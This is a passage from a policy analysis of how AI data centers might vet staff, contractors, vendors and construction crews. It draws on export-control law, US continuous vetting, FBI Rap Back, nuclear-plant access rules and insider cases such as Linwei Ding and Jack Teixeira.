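This is probably the best of these models for an AI data center. Some Australian data centers already fall under the scheme because they store or process important data for government or other critical industries. It lets the operator benefit from intelligence files without reading them, but the operator still has to decide how to handle an unfavorable result that it may not fully understand. For the invented site's 20 custodians, the safe choice would be to refuse access, subject to whatever appeal the law allows.

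Article 14 of the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 requires member states to set conditions under which operators of essential services can request background checks. The checks can cover people in sensitive roles, applicants for those roles, and anyone with direct or remote access to the operator's premises or control systems. Each check must at least confirm the person's identity and look for crimes relevant to the job. Authorities in other member states have 10 working days to answer a request for criminal records. Member states may also choose to use intelligence.

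However, Article 14 does not apply to data centers by default. The directive counts them as digital infrastructure, and Article 8 exempts that sector from the chapter on background checks, largely because a separate cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers it. NIS2 requires "human resources security" but does not give operators a right to request government checks. A member state can extend the checks to data centers through national law, so a company with sites in two EU countries may be able to get its technicians checked in only one of them.

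## Foreign nationals, contractors and construction crews

Background checks work best on people who have lived for years in the country running the check. Many people who build AI systems have not, and the US clearance system mostly excludes them. A non-citizen can get at most a limited access authorization, which covers specified information for a particular contract, up to the Secret level. The employer must show that the contract urgently needs the person's unusual skill and that no suitable citizen is readily available. The government must also be willing to release the information to the person's own country and able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life.

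AI companies could not staff themselves on those terms. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. It also cites a finding by MacroPolo, a think tank, that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China. The article may have mixed up two groups, because an earlier edition of MacroPolo's tracker gave 38% as the Chinese-educated share of top researchers at US institutions in 2022. In April 2026, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team said that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies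 Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

Hardware suppliers are just as international. Nvidia develops much of its networking equipment in Israel, and Taiwanese companies assemble most AI servers, so the engineer who best understands a fault may be a foreign national working outside the United States.

These talent figures describe researchers, some of whom have since become US citizens. Nobody seems to publish the share of foreign nationals among data-center technicians, and it could be much lower than among researchers. A rule that would severely disrupt a research lab might therefore exclude only a few data-center staff.

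Operator-run vetting doesn't have to exclude noncitizens, since nuclear plants and airports may admit foreigners who have the right to work in the country. But the operator must still obey export law, which defines a foreign person more narrowly than the clearance system does. Suppose that 25 of the 60 foreign nationals at the invented site are permanent residents and 35 have temporary work visas. Suppose also that 10 of the 60 are Chinese citizens.

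| Rule | Whom it excludes or restricts | People at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Full security clearance | Everyone who is not a US citizen | 60 |
| Deemed-export rules | Everyone except citizens, permanent residents, and protected refugees and asylees | 35 |
| A ban on Chinese citizens | Chinese citizens, whatever their immigration status | 10 |

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

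The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology that also has military uses. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A company that would need a license to send a design file to India generally needs one to show it to an Indian engineer in Texas.

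The EAR classify a person by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military technical data, also count every country where the person used to be a citizen. An engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

Companies manage this with a technology control plan, a set of written procedures for who may access controlled technology and how. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Companies in other industries log who opens stored files, but an AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored. Just Security recommends that AI companies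 instead log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce.

For screening, the article cites section 126.18 of the ITAR, under which nationality alone does not bar a person from defense technology. The employer can instead screen for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries such as China. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business ties, a home or a salary there, and other signs that the person might pass technology on.

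The State Department wrote this section for foreign companies that receive US defense equipment and employ people from third countries. It does not permit a US company to share anything with its own foreign staff, so an AI company can borrow the test but cannot rely on the exemption. The test is also stricter than it first appears, because a person with substantive contacts is presumed to pose a risk, and "continuing contact with nationals" could describe anyone who regularly phones their parents in Beijing. A data-center rule that borrows the test should separate ordinary family contact from contact with officials, state companies or recruiters. It should also take into account whether a foreign government could pressure the person through their relatives.

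Suppose the invented site employs three people on work visas: an Indian hardware technician, a Canadian administrator who was formerly a Chinese citizen, and a Chinese weight custodian.

A foreign technician who replaces failed servers using manuals that any customer can get probably receives no controlled technology. To comply with export rules, the operator may only need to confirm the technician's immigration status, search the government's lists of restricted parties, and keep design files and unpublished firmware code out of reach. Those rules only cover the release of information, and a technician could also damage a server, so the site still needs the deep vetting it gives technicians of any nationality.

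The administrator can read source code and perhaps use an unreleased model. If the administrator asks that model about chip manufacturing, the answer could be controlled technology. The operator should therefore log the administrator's use of models and review the person's contacts with China, including travel and financial ties. The ITAR also treat this person as Chinese, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. The safest course is to exclude the administrator from tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, which few administrators need to run.

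The custodian has the most valuable access, but the law on that access is unsettled. A January 2025 rule put export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The site can therefore probably employ the custodian without a license for now. Just Security recommends the most rigorous vetting for anyone who can move raw weights, using a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and the guidelines on foreign influence and finances that clearance adjudicators apply.

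If the government required a license, the operator would have to apply for one specifically for the custodian and submit the custodian's resume, which officials would check for signs that the technology might reach unauthorized people. The custodian could not do the controlled work while the application was pending. License exceptions let nationals of some partner countries receive certain technology without this process, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

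### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In his letter, he expressly included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

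The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

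The government backed down in two steps. A second letter, on June 26, let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees", as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The letter did not mention Fable 5. On June 30, a third letter lifted the 18-day-old license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

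The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown calls the move novel because the department's January 2025 rule had applied to model weights, not whole models. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. No court settled the question. A customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

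A similar order could disrupt a data center as well as an AI lab. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, foreign staff who maintain AI infrastructure could also need licenses. If the 35 visa holders at the invented site include 3 custodians, 12 administrators and 15 technicians, the site would immediately lose 30 people from its deep group. Each of the four custodian crews has one spare, so losing 3 custodians could leave three crews without a spare. The 25 permanent residents could keep working because they are not foreign persons under export law.

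The government has kept the option of doing this again. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that such letters do not need the interagency review that license applications go through. He also said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies do not cooperate voluntarily, and that he expected more rules on model releases (S&P Global, 2026).

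Later action has focused more on customers than on staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on the remote use of advanced chips. Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, a data center needs a license for controlled computing equipment that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of early December, BIS did not appear to have published any general rule on foreign employees' access to AI models.

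An operator that records each person's export status next to their badge and account permissions can suspend the right people within an hour. Anthropic's experience with its customers suggests that a company without these records may have to shut everyone out. The operator should also check that no crew depends entirely on visa holders.

### When an employer can require citizenship

An operator usually cannot legally hire only US citizens. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer with more than three workers may not refuse to hire someone because of citizenship status if that person is a citizen, a recent permanent resident, a refugee or an asylee. A permanent resident can lose this protection by not applying for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The section also bans national-origin discrimination by small employers, and a broader civil-rights law covers those with 15 or more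 workers.

The main exception applies when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A defense contract that requires clearances therefore lets the operator limit those jobs to citizens, but a private customer's request for a citizens-only crew does not. A regulator that wants only citizens in certain data-center jobs should put that requirement in the regulation itself, because a condition in one facility's license might not qualify for the exception.

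Employers often assume that export law already gives them permission. It doesn't, because permanent residents, refugees and asylees can receive controlled technology on the same terms as citizens. The Justice Department has reached settlements with several companies that made this mistake:

| Employer | What it did | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance, a law firm (2018) | Kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a document review that involved ITAR data | $132,000 |
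| Honda Aircraft (2019) | Advertised jobs with unlawful citizenship requirements | $44,626 |
| General Motors (2023) | Made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport as part of its export checks | $365,000 |

The department also sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and asylees, but it dropped the case in February 2025.

These penalties are small, while a willful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious compliance officer will tend to exclude too many people. General Motors' mistake is the easiest to repeat, because the same human resources office often checks both the right to work and export status. The operator should keep the two checks separate, ask every candidate for a given job the same export questions, and accept any valid proof that someone is a permanent resident, refugee or asylee.

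Section 1324b does not protect visa holders against citizenship-status discrimination, so an operator may generally turn one down because the job would need an export license. But an operator that hires Indian visa holders and automatically rejects Chinese ones risks a national-origin discrimination claim.

### Excluding nationalities or judging individuals

Supporters of exclusion worry more about governments pressuring loyal employees than about disloyal ones. Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee want to limit access to US national laboratories by people from adversary countries. They cite more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). They also point to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An engineer who passes every check could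 still be pressured later through family in China, for example by a threat to a brother's job.

Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley made a similar case in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The letter cites a 2025 report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people abroad and pressures those who work on advanced AI. The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many have access to model weights, and whether any jobs are closed to them.

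Exclusion is also quick to apply, and it does not depend on applicants telling the truth about foreign contacts that a private employer cannot check. Stolen weights cannot be recovered, so even a small risk may not be worth taking. Exclusion could also cause little disruption to a data center. If one of the invented site's 20 custodians is a Chinese citizen, closing that job to Chinese citizens would mean moving one person.

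The first argument for judging individuals is that a nationality rule misses some people. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an encrypted recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The charge remains unproven, and prosecutors have not accused him of spying for a government.

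The engineer is a Saudi citizen, so a ban on Chinese nationals would not have covered him. Nor would a deemed-export rule, because he had been a permanent resident since 2020. He was due for a citizenship interview the next month, after which even a citizens-only rule might have let him in. His contacts were more revealing than his nationality or immigration status. Prosecutors say he communicated frequently with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture (Associated Press, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). He also had at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia.

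A contacts review might have flagged him, but only if he had disclosed these ties or the government had known of them. Such ties also don't prove much alone, since many engineers keep a bank account in their home country and get job offers from abroad. A single case cannot show which approach catches more spies, and no public data show how often AI insiders act for the country of their citizenship.

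A nationality rule would also miss some people who are exposed to pressure through their families. A naturalized American with parents in Shanghai is as exposed as a Chinese citizen with parents there. Excluding everyone of Chinese origin would be unlawful discrimination, so some individual review is necessary anyway. Just Security adds that broad exclusion would push good researchers toward foreign competitors, including China. This is a serious problem for labs, but a weaker objection to a nationality rule for a few dozen custodian jobs.

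Judging people individually seems better for most jobs, provided the assessors are competent. Large AI companies are building that expertise. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025. Pay in the field can reach $500,000, which a small data-center operator is unlikely to match.

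The government could fill the gap. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, lists personnel vetting among the ways agencies may assist AI companies. An agency could check an engineer's contacts against intelligence files and send the operator only a recommendation, much as Australia's AusCheck does. This would also ease some conflicts between counterintelligence checks and state employment law.

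For custodians, the operator could adapt a stricter test from the limited access authorization and refuse anyone whose last ten years nobody can properly investigate, rather than rely on nationality alone. This test might pass a Chinese citizen who has lived in California for 12 years and reject an American who spent the past decade in Beijing. The reviewer would still have to consider relatives abroad, because family pressure would remain a danger.

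### Vetting a vendor's engineer

The hypothetical site's 150 contract workers are there regularly, but other outsiders come only when something breaks. A field engineer from a cooling company may visit thirty data centers a year and get an hour's notice of the next job. If every site vetted the engineer separately, the vetting would take much longer than the repair.

The vendor is best placed to collect the evidence because it knows its employee and can start early, but it loses money whenever its engineer cannot work. The site operator should therefore make the final decision, as nuclear plants do, and regularly check a sample of the vendor's original files. A letter stating that "all staff have passed background checks" is not enough, since each check could have been a two-minute database search.

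Sites could save a lot of work by accepting each other's vetting results. If a vendor has 200 field engineers who may each visit any of 50 sites, vetting them separately at every site would take 10,000 investigations instead of 200. Nuclear plants share results through a common database, and cleared contractors can rely on government records when they visit one another. Data centers have neither system, so each operator has to negotiate its own arrangement.

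A site that wants to rely on another's decision should confirm at least these points:

- The first site vetted the engineer for work at least as sensitive, and investigated the same subjects.
- The result is recent, and the engineer has not had a long gap in employment since.
- The person at the gate is the one whom the first site vetted. A photograph sent in advance is better than a company badge.
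- The first site will report any withdrawal of access on the same day.
- The engineer has consented to the sharing and can correct errors.

A site that accepts another site's vetting result should still be free to refuse access. A cooling engineer who can do little harm at a site that runs ordinary web servers might be able to shut down a training run elsewhere. Staff at the second site may also know something that staff at the first did not, such as a dispute between the engineer and one of the second site's managers.

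Operators need to check the export status of a vendor's staff separately at each site, because sites may hold different technology. They also have to check who is helping remotely. A field engineer in Virginia may connect a laptop to a specialist in another country, and any controlled technology that reaches the specialist is an ordinary export. The operator can prevent this by lending the engineer a laptop and blocking outside connections.

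### What an escort has to understand

Outsiders who can't pass vetting in time are usually escorted instead. This can work badly when the escort doesn't understand the job, as the news organization ProPublica showed in July 2025. Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. These engineers could not have direct access, so Americans with security clearances acted as "digital escorts". An engineer described the task and supplied commands, and the escort entered them into the government's system.

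The escorts had clearances, but many had far less technical skill than the engineers in China they were supervising. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and one advertisement for the job offered $18 an hour. As a result, the engineers effectively decided what happened on the system. If an engineer had sent a script to repair a storage fault, with an extra line that copied an encryption key, an escort who could not read the script would have run it.

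ProPublica reported no cases of the engineers abusing the arrangement. Microsoft said it had followed government requirements and had other safeguards, including a review process for requests. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the department's cloud systems, and the department later barred its cloud vendors from using staff based there.

The arrangement survived for years partly because it met a formal requirement about who touched the system. A data-center rule should instead require escorts who can stop a harmful action in time, because a recording of the session would help investigators but could not undo the theft of a key. Before work begins, the escort should be able to explain what each step will do and what a dangerous variation would look like. The escort should run only code that a qualified person has already read, and should have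 the authority to stop the job without asking the vendor.

In the server hall, a technician who understands cooling systems but not network switches should not escort an engineer who is updating a switch. For rare equipment, the vendor's engineer may be the only expert available, leaving no one on staff who can follow the work. The operator could then remove the weights and keys from the affected machines before the repair starts, or have a second, independent engineer check the repair plan.

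### Construction crews

Building a data center may take several times as many people as running it. Nuclear regulation offers one way to limit the vetting. At a new reactor, the full access authorization program must begin before fuel enters the protected area. The NRC granted the operator of Vogtle Units 3 and 4, two new reactors in Georgia, an exemption to start later. Its 2026 proposal would generally let new plants wait until the first fuel is loaded into the reactor.

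This makes sense for radiation, because fresh uranium fuel is only slightly radioactive and a reactor that has never run cannot melt down. Before the reactor is fueled, a saboteur on the building site can cause expensive damage but not a major radioactive release. Workers who build parts important to safety or security still come under a fitness-for-duty program. The NRC now proposes to let companies escort these workers instead of enrolling them in the program.

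Vetting that begins when the first model weights arrive at a data center would start too late. There is nothing to copy before then, but a construction worker can plant something that starts working after the worker has left. An electrician could hide a small transmitter behind a wall panel, a network installer could add a device to a cable tray, and someone who installs door controllers could leave an extra password in them.

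In the 1980s, the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy building in Moscow, some of them inside the concrete. It eventually removed the top floors and had American workers build new ones. US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence now require a construction security plan before work starts.

The better match for initial fuel load is therefore the arrival of the first equipment that will remain connected to the protected systems. This includes network switches and servers, as well as the controls for doors, cameras, power and cooling. Some hiding places appear even earlier, so screening should become stricter in stages:

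| Stage | What a worker could leave behind | Screening and other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ground works and outer structure | Little that could reach the computers, apart from devices hidden in concrete | Identity and right to work; inspection of concrete and conduits around the future halls |
| Inner walls, ducts and cabling | Transmitters, extra cables, hidden openings | Basic vetting; photographs before each wall is closed |
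| Doors, cameras, controls, network equipment and servers | Altered firmware, hidden accounts, added devices | Deep vetting for anyone who works alone; a qualified escort for everyone else |
| First weights or keys on site | Copies of the model, as well as all of the above | The full program for permanent staff |

Suppose 4,000 people work on the invented site during construction, but only 500 install equipment at the third stage. Deeply vetting all 4,000 would take almost 12 times as many investigations as vetting the site's permanent deep group of 340. Vetting 500 is manageable, but it is still a lot of work for people who may stay only a few months. Using escorts would reduce the number of people to vet, but one escort for every five installers would mean 100 escorts if all 500 worked at once, and each would have trouble watching five people work inside server racks. It would be more practical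 to deeply vet a core crew for the network and security equipment and escort the workers who bolt down racks.

Vetting will miss some people, so the operator should also search for anything they may have left behind. Before the weights arrive, it can reinstall firmware from copies signed by the manufacturer, replace every password and key used during construction, and compare the cabling with the photographs and drawings. People other than the installers should do these checks. The checks might miss a well-made implant, but planting one is riskier for an installer who expects an inspection.

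Many data centers are almost always under construction somewhere on site. The company may run a model in one hall while a crew fits out the next, just as construction continued at Vogtle next to operating reactors. The operator should therefore decide separately for each hall whether it counts as under construction or in service, and treat shared cable routes, power rooms and security systems as already in service. An electrician who has passed only a basic check may be fine to work unescorted in the empty hall, but needs an escort to open a cable duct that also serves the operating hall.

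## Checking people after access is granted

A background check describes a person as they were on the day it finished. A technician with no debts at hiring may owe $80,000 two years later. An administrator may get a tempting offer from a foreign company or resent missing a promotion. In 2013, the predecessor of the British security agency NPSA published a study of more than 120 insider cases. Only 6% involved someone who had joined the organization intending to harm it.

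There are three established ways to notice such changes. The US government searches databases for new records about people with clearances, the FBI reports new arrests to some employers, and nuclear plants train their staff to watch for worrying behavior.

### Linwei Ding's years at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centers. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took over 2,000 pages, including designs for Google's sixth-generation AI chip, according to Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*. Lyons co-founded a group that campaigns against economic espionage. The indictment gives the sequence of events:

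| Date | What happened | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal account | Google, from its network logs |
| June 2022 | A Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month | Google, if he had reported it |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stayed in China and met investors on the startup's behalf | Google, from travel and login records |
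| By May 2023 | He had founded his own AI company in China and was running it | Google, from a search of public sources |
| November 2023 | He pitched that company at an investor conference in Beijing | Anyone in the audience |
| December 2023 | He copied more files, and badge records placed him in a US office on days when he was in China | Google, which noticed the copying |

When Google questioned him that December, Ding said he had kept the new files as a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted them, but he did not mention the files he had copied earlier. Google learned about the Beijing pitch only three weeks later, after he had resigned. It then locked his laptop, searched its older logs and found the year of copying.

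No check at hiring could have found the thefts, because the first known one came about three years later. Repeating an ordinary background check probably would not have helped either, since nothing in the case suggests an earlier arrest or unpaid debts. The SL5 draft's 13-month interval for rescreening weight custodians is longer than the whole first period of copying.

The useful signals were a second job, a long trip and Google's own logs, and each looked more serious beside the others. The case suggests that operators should require staff to report outside work and should search old logs as soon as the first warning appears. If Google had searched its old logs when it first questioned Ding, it would have found the earlier copying about three weeks sooner. But the files had already been outside the company for months by then, so a limit on copying would have protected them better than any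 review of Ding.

### Government continuous vetting

Continuous vetting lasts for as long as a person holds a clearance or another sensitive government job. It works in four steps:

1. Software compares each enrolled person's details with government and commercial databases. ODNI (2020) lists seven categories: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records.
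2. A new record, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt, produces an alert.
3. Staff check whether the alert is valid and worth investigating.
4. Investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators decide what happens to the clearance.

According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency may work with the person to resolve a problem before it grows, or it may suspend or revoke the clearance. Officials would rather hear about a problem from the employee first, and one quoted in a 2021 Department of War article called self-reporting "a critical piece of continuous vetting". Reporting a drunk-driving arrest the next morning, rather than waiting for it to appear in a database, is some evidence of honesty.

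DCSA (2025) reports that it had about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025. By spring 2026, the system covered 78% of the people the government intends to enroll, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Coverage was only 54% for people in public-trust jobs that do not affect national security. Contractors' employees make up about a quarter of the total. Jamison reports 948,000 of them and ClearanceJobs reports 984,000. Both figures come from the same official's remarks, so one source probably swapped two digits.

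Alert numbers depend heavily on what an agency counts. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000, as high. DCSA monitors far more people, yet a chart from the Performance Accountability Council shows fewer than 180,000 alerts in any quarter. DHS may be counting every database match and DCSA only the matches its staff take up.

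DHS has roughly 260,000 employees, so at its alert rate the invented site's 600 badge holders would produce over 1,100 alerts a quarter, about 23 of them high risk. At DCSA's rate, they would produce at most 26 alerts a quarter. One analyst could handle 26 alerts in a few days a month, but 1,100 would require a small team or very good software.

The council publishes how many alerts revealed something new, but not how many led to someone losing a clearance. Without that figure, nobody outside the government can judge how much the system catches. Other official vetting data also deserve caution, since GAO found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable.

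An alert also has no effect until someone acts on it. As an earlier section described, the queue of alerts that needed a full investigation tripled in a single quarter of 2026, to 27,000. DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. ClearanceJobs reports that one participant at a NISPPAC meeting said DCSA appears to contact some employees directly and involve the company's security officer only later. That officer usually has a current phone number for the person and knows what they have access to.

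Slow decisions can leave people in place despite known concerns. Newhouse (2026), in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*, describes an inspector general's report on such cases at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. DHS disputes the suggestion that the employees worked for years without proper vetting. Pedersen (2026), in *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct*, argues that new federal rules may give agencies another way to act on what continuous vetting uncovers, if they are ready to use it.

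At the end of June 2026, DCSA retired periodic reinvestigations, the repeat background checks that cleared people used to undergo every five or ten years. New orders for them had already fallen from 7,716 in early 2025 to 73 in spring 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A few exceptions remain, and people still update their questionnaires every five years.

Continuous vetting is faster than periodic reinvestigation but less thorough. Under a five-year cycle, an arrest could go unnoticed for two and a half years on average, whereas an alert may arrive within days. A Top Secret reinvestigation, however, included interviews, in which a neighbor might mention a new car or a bitter divorce that no database records. The council itself rates the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late. It expects the full version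 in fiscal 2028, which depends on the troubled NBIS computer system.

An AI company cannot enroll its commercial staff in this system, because the laws behind it cover government personnel and cleared contractors. It can buy monitoring of court and credit records, within the limits of employment law, but it has no access to the government's travel, terrorism or suspicious-transaction data. Of the seven categories, foreign travel is the most likely to have raised a question about Ding.

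### FBI Rap Back

Rap Back covers criminal history well but nothing else. An employer with legal authority to request an FBI fingerprint check sends in a person's prints and asks the FBI to keep them on file. If police anywhere in the country later arrest that person and submit fingerprints, the FBI's system matches the two sets and sends the employer a notice. Depending on the subscription, the employer may also receive notice of a warrant or the outcome of a case. The employer must cancel the subscription when the person leaves, because it no longer has a legal reason to receive the notices.

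Someone has to confirm that each notice concerns the right person, find out what happened and judge whether it affects the job. If 1% of the invented site's 600 badge holders were arrested each year, the operator would receive about six notices a year, few enough to look into each one properly.

Rap Back has several gaps:

- It misses a case in which police issue a summons without taking fingerprints.
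- It does not cover most arrests abroad.
- It shows nothing about debt, foreign contacts or a secret second job.
- It reports an investigation only once there is an arrest or a warrant, so it would have told Google about Ding two months after he left.

For a data center, the legal gap is the largest. An employer can subscribe to Rap Back only if a law already entitles it to FBI records, and data-center operators generally have no such law. A statute that gave them access to FBI checks should also cover Rap Back. Otherwise, they would see a custodian's criminal record at hiring but no later additions to it.

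### Watching for changes in behavior at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants also rely on coworkers to notice changes in each other's behavior. Under 10 CFR 73.56, everyone with unescorted access is subject to the plant's behavioral observation program and also serves as an observer in it. They learn which changes to watch for before they start, take a test on the material, and repeat the training about once a year.

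Suppose an electrician notices that a colleague has begun asking about alarm systems unrelated to the colleague's job. The electrician must report this to a supervisor, another designated manager or the reviewing official. A supervisor or manager who receives the report must promptly pass it to the reviewing official, who must reassess the colleague's access. If the official has reason to doubt the colleague's reliability, the colleague loses access while the inquiry continues.

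Workers must also report their own arrests, charges and required court appearances, except for minor matters such as speeding tickets. Supervisors review each person at least once a year. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for certain critical jobs.

Of the three methods, only this one can detect a grievance before it leads to a crime. It needs no access to government files, so a data center could adopt most of it now. It works less well for people whom colleagues rarely see. The hypothetical site's remote administrators might go weeks without discussing anything beyond status updates, so their supervisors would learn more from unusual logins than from their mood.

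### The warnings about Jack Teixeira

Observation fails if people don't report the problems they see. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit and had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents in online chat groups until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

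The Air Force inspector general's report, released that December, found that members of his unit knew of up to four suspicious incidents. In September 2022, someone saw him taking notes from classified material, and his superiors told him to stop. In October, he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, and his superiors told him to stop looking into intelligence he did not need. In January 2023, a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his job.

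A few people knew most of the facts and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, partly because they feared that the officials would "overreact". The inspector general concluded that one complete report would probably have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Much like a data-center technician or administrator, Teixeira needed access to the system but not to the information on it. He also worked night shifts on a three-person crew whose members could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed. His unit had not learned of concerns that came up during his clearance investigation, so his supervisors judged each incident without that information.

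A 2003 study for the Department of Defense found that supervisors and coworkers would report behavior with an obvious link to security but were reluctant to report personal problems such as drinking or debt. An operator can make reporting easier by letting staff go straight to the reviewing official. It can also keep the first response to a report mild, because people will stop making reports if every one leads to a colleague losing access.

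### The NRC's proposals for repeat checks

The NRC proposed in June 2026 to relax the checks that follow access, along with the changes to hiring checks and drug tests that an earlier section covered. Three parts matter here:

| Subject | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | Repeat check every three or five years | Less frequent for plants that join a government notification service such as Rap Back |
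| Credit history | Repeat check on the same schedule | No repeat check |
| Supervisor's review | Every year for everyone | Every year only if the supervisor does not see the person often enough to form a sound opinion |

The agency argues that automatic notices greatly reduce the need to repeat criminal checks. The argument is persuasive because the plant would learn of an arrest in days instead of years. Some full checks are still worth keeping, since a court may add an old conviction to the record late, or an arrest may reach the FBI without usable fingerprints.

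However, plants that join the service would also have to reauthorize their access lists for vital areas less often. These reviews, now due at least every 31 days, check whether each person still needs to enter the area, which Rap Back's arrest notifications don't show. If a technician moves to another team in March and keeps the old access until December, Rap Back would not report it, because no crime has occurred. A data-center rule should let operators that join a notification service run fewer criminal checks, but should not let them review access less often.

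The NRC writes that operating experience shows repeat credit checks "add little value" and that criminal updates and behavioral observation identify problems better. It gives no figures in its explanation. But the government's continuous vetting still includes credit reports. The difference may come from different threats. Nuclear plants plan mainly for saboteurs, while a foreign intelligence service that wants model weights will look for someone who needs money. The site could limit repeat credit checks to the 340 people in its deep group and use the results to decide whom to talk to.

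A credit report can also miss sudden wealth, which is the more telling change. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994, paid cash for a $540,000 house. He also passed two polygraph tests while spying.

The annual review is useful even where a supervisor already deals with the person regularly, though the NRC calls it redundant in that case. Teixeira's superiors saw him often and had formed an opinion of him, but they had no fixed date by which they had to write it down and send it to someone else. If a review took 15 minutes, covering the site's deep group would take 85 hours a year, which is little time for a signed answer to "Do you know of any concern that you have not reported?" The exemption would also let supervisors decide whether they know their own staff well enough to skip the review, and few will say that they don't.

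A separate proposal applies to hospitals, laboratories and companies that hold dangerous radioactive material. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would end the background reinvestigation that people with unescorted access undergo every 10 years. The agency says no licensee has revoked anyone's access because of a reinvestigation since the requirement took effect in March 2013.

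That is evidence, but it is weaker than it seems. Suppose licensees had reinvestigated 10,000 people and five of them (one in 2,000) were hostile. A check with a one-in-five chance of catching each of the five would catch one on average, but none about 33% of the time. It is also impossible to tell from the record whether the prospect of a new check kept anyone honest. Still, a 10-year interval is too long to protect much, and the NRC points out that licensees can already withdraw access whenever they learn something new.

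### Whether monitoring detects or deters insiders

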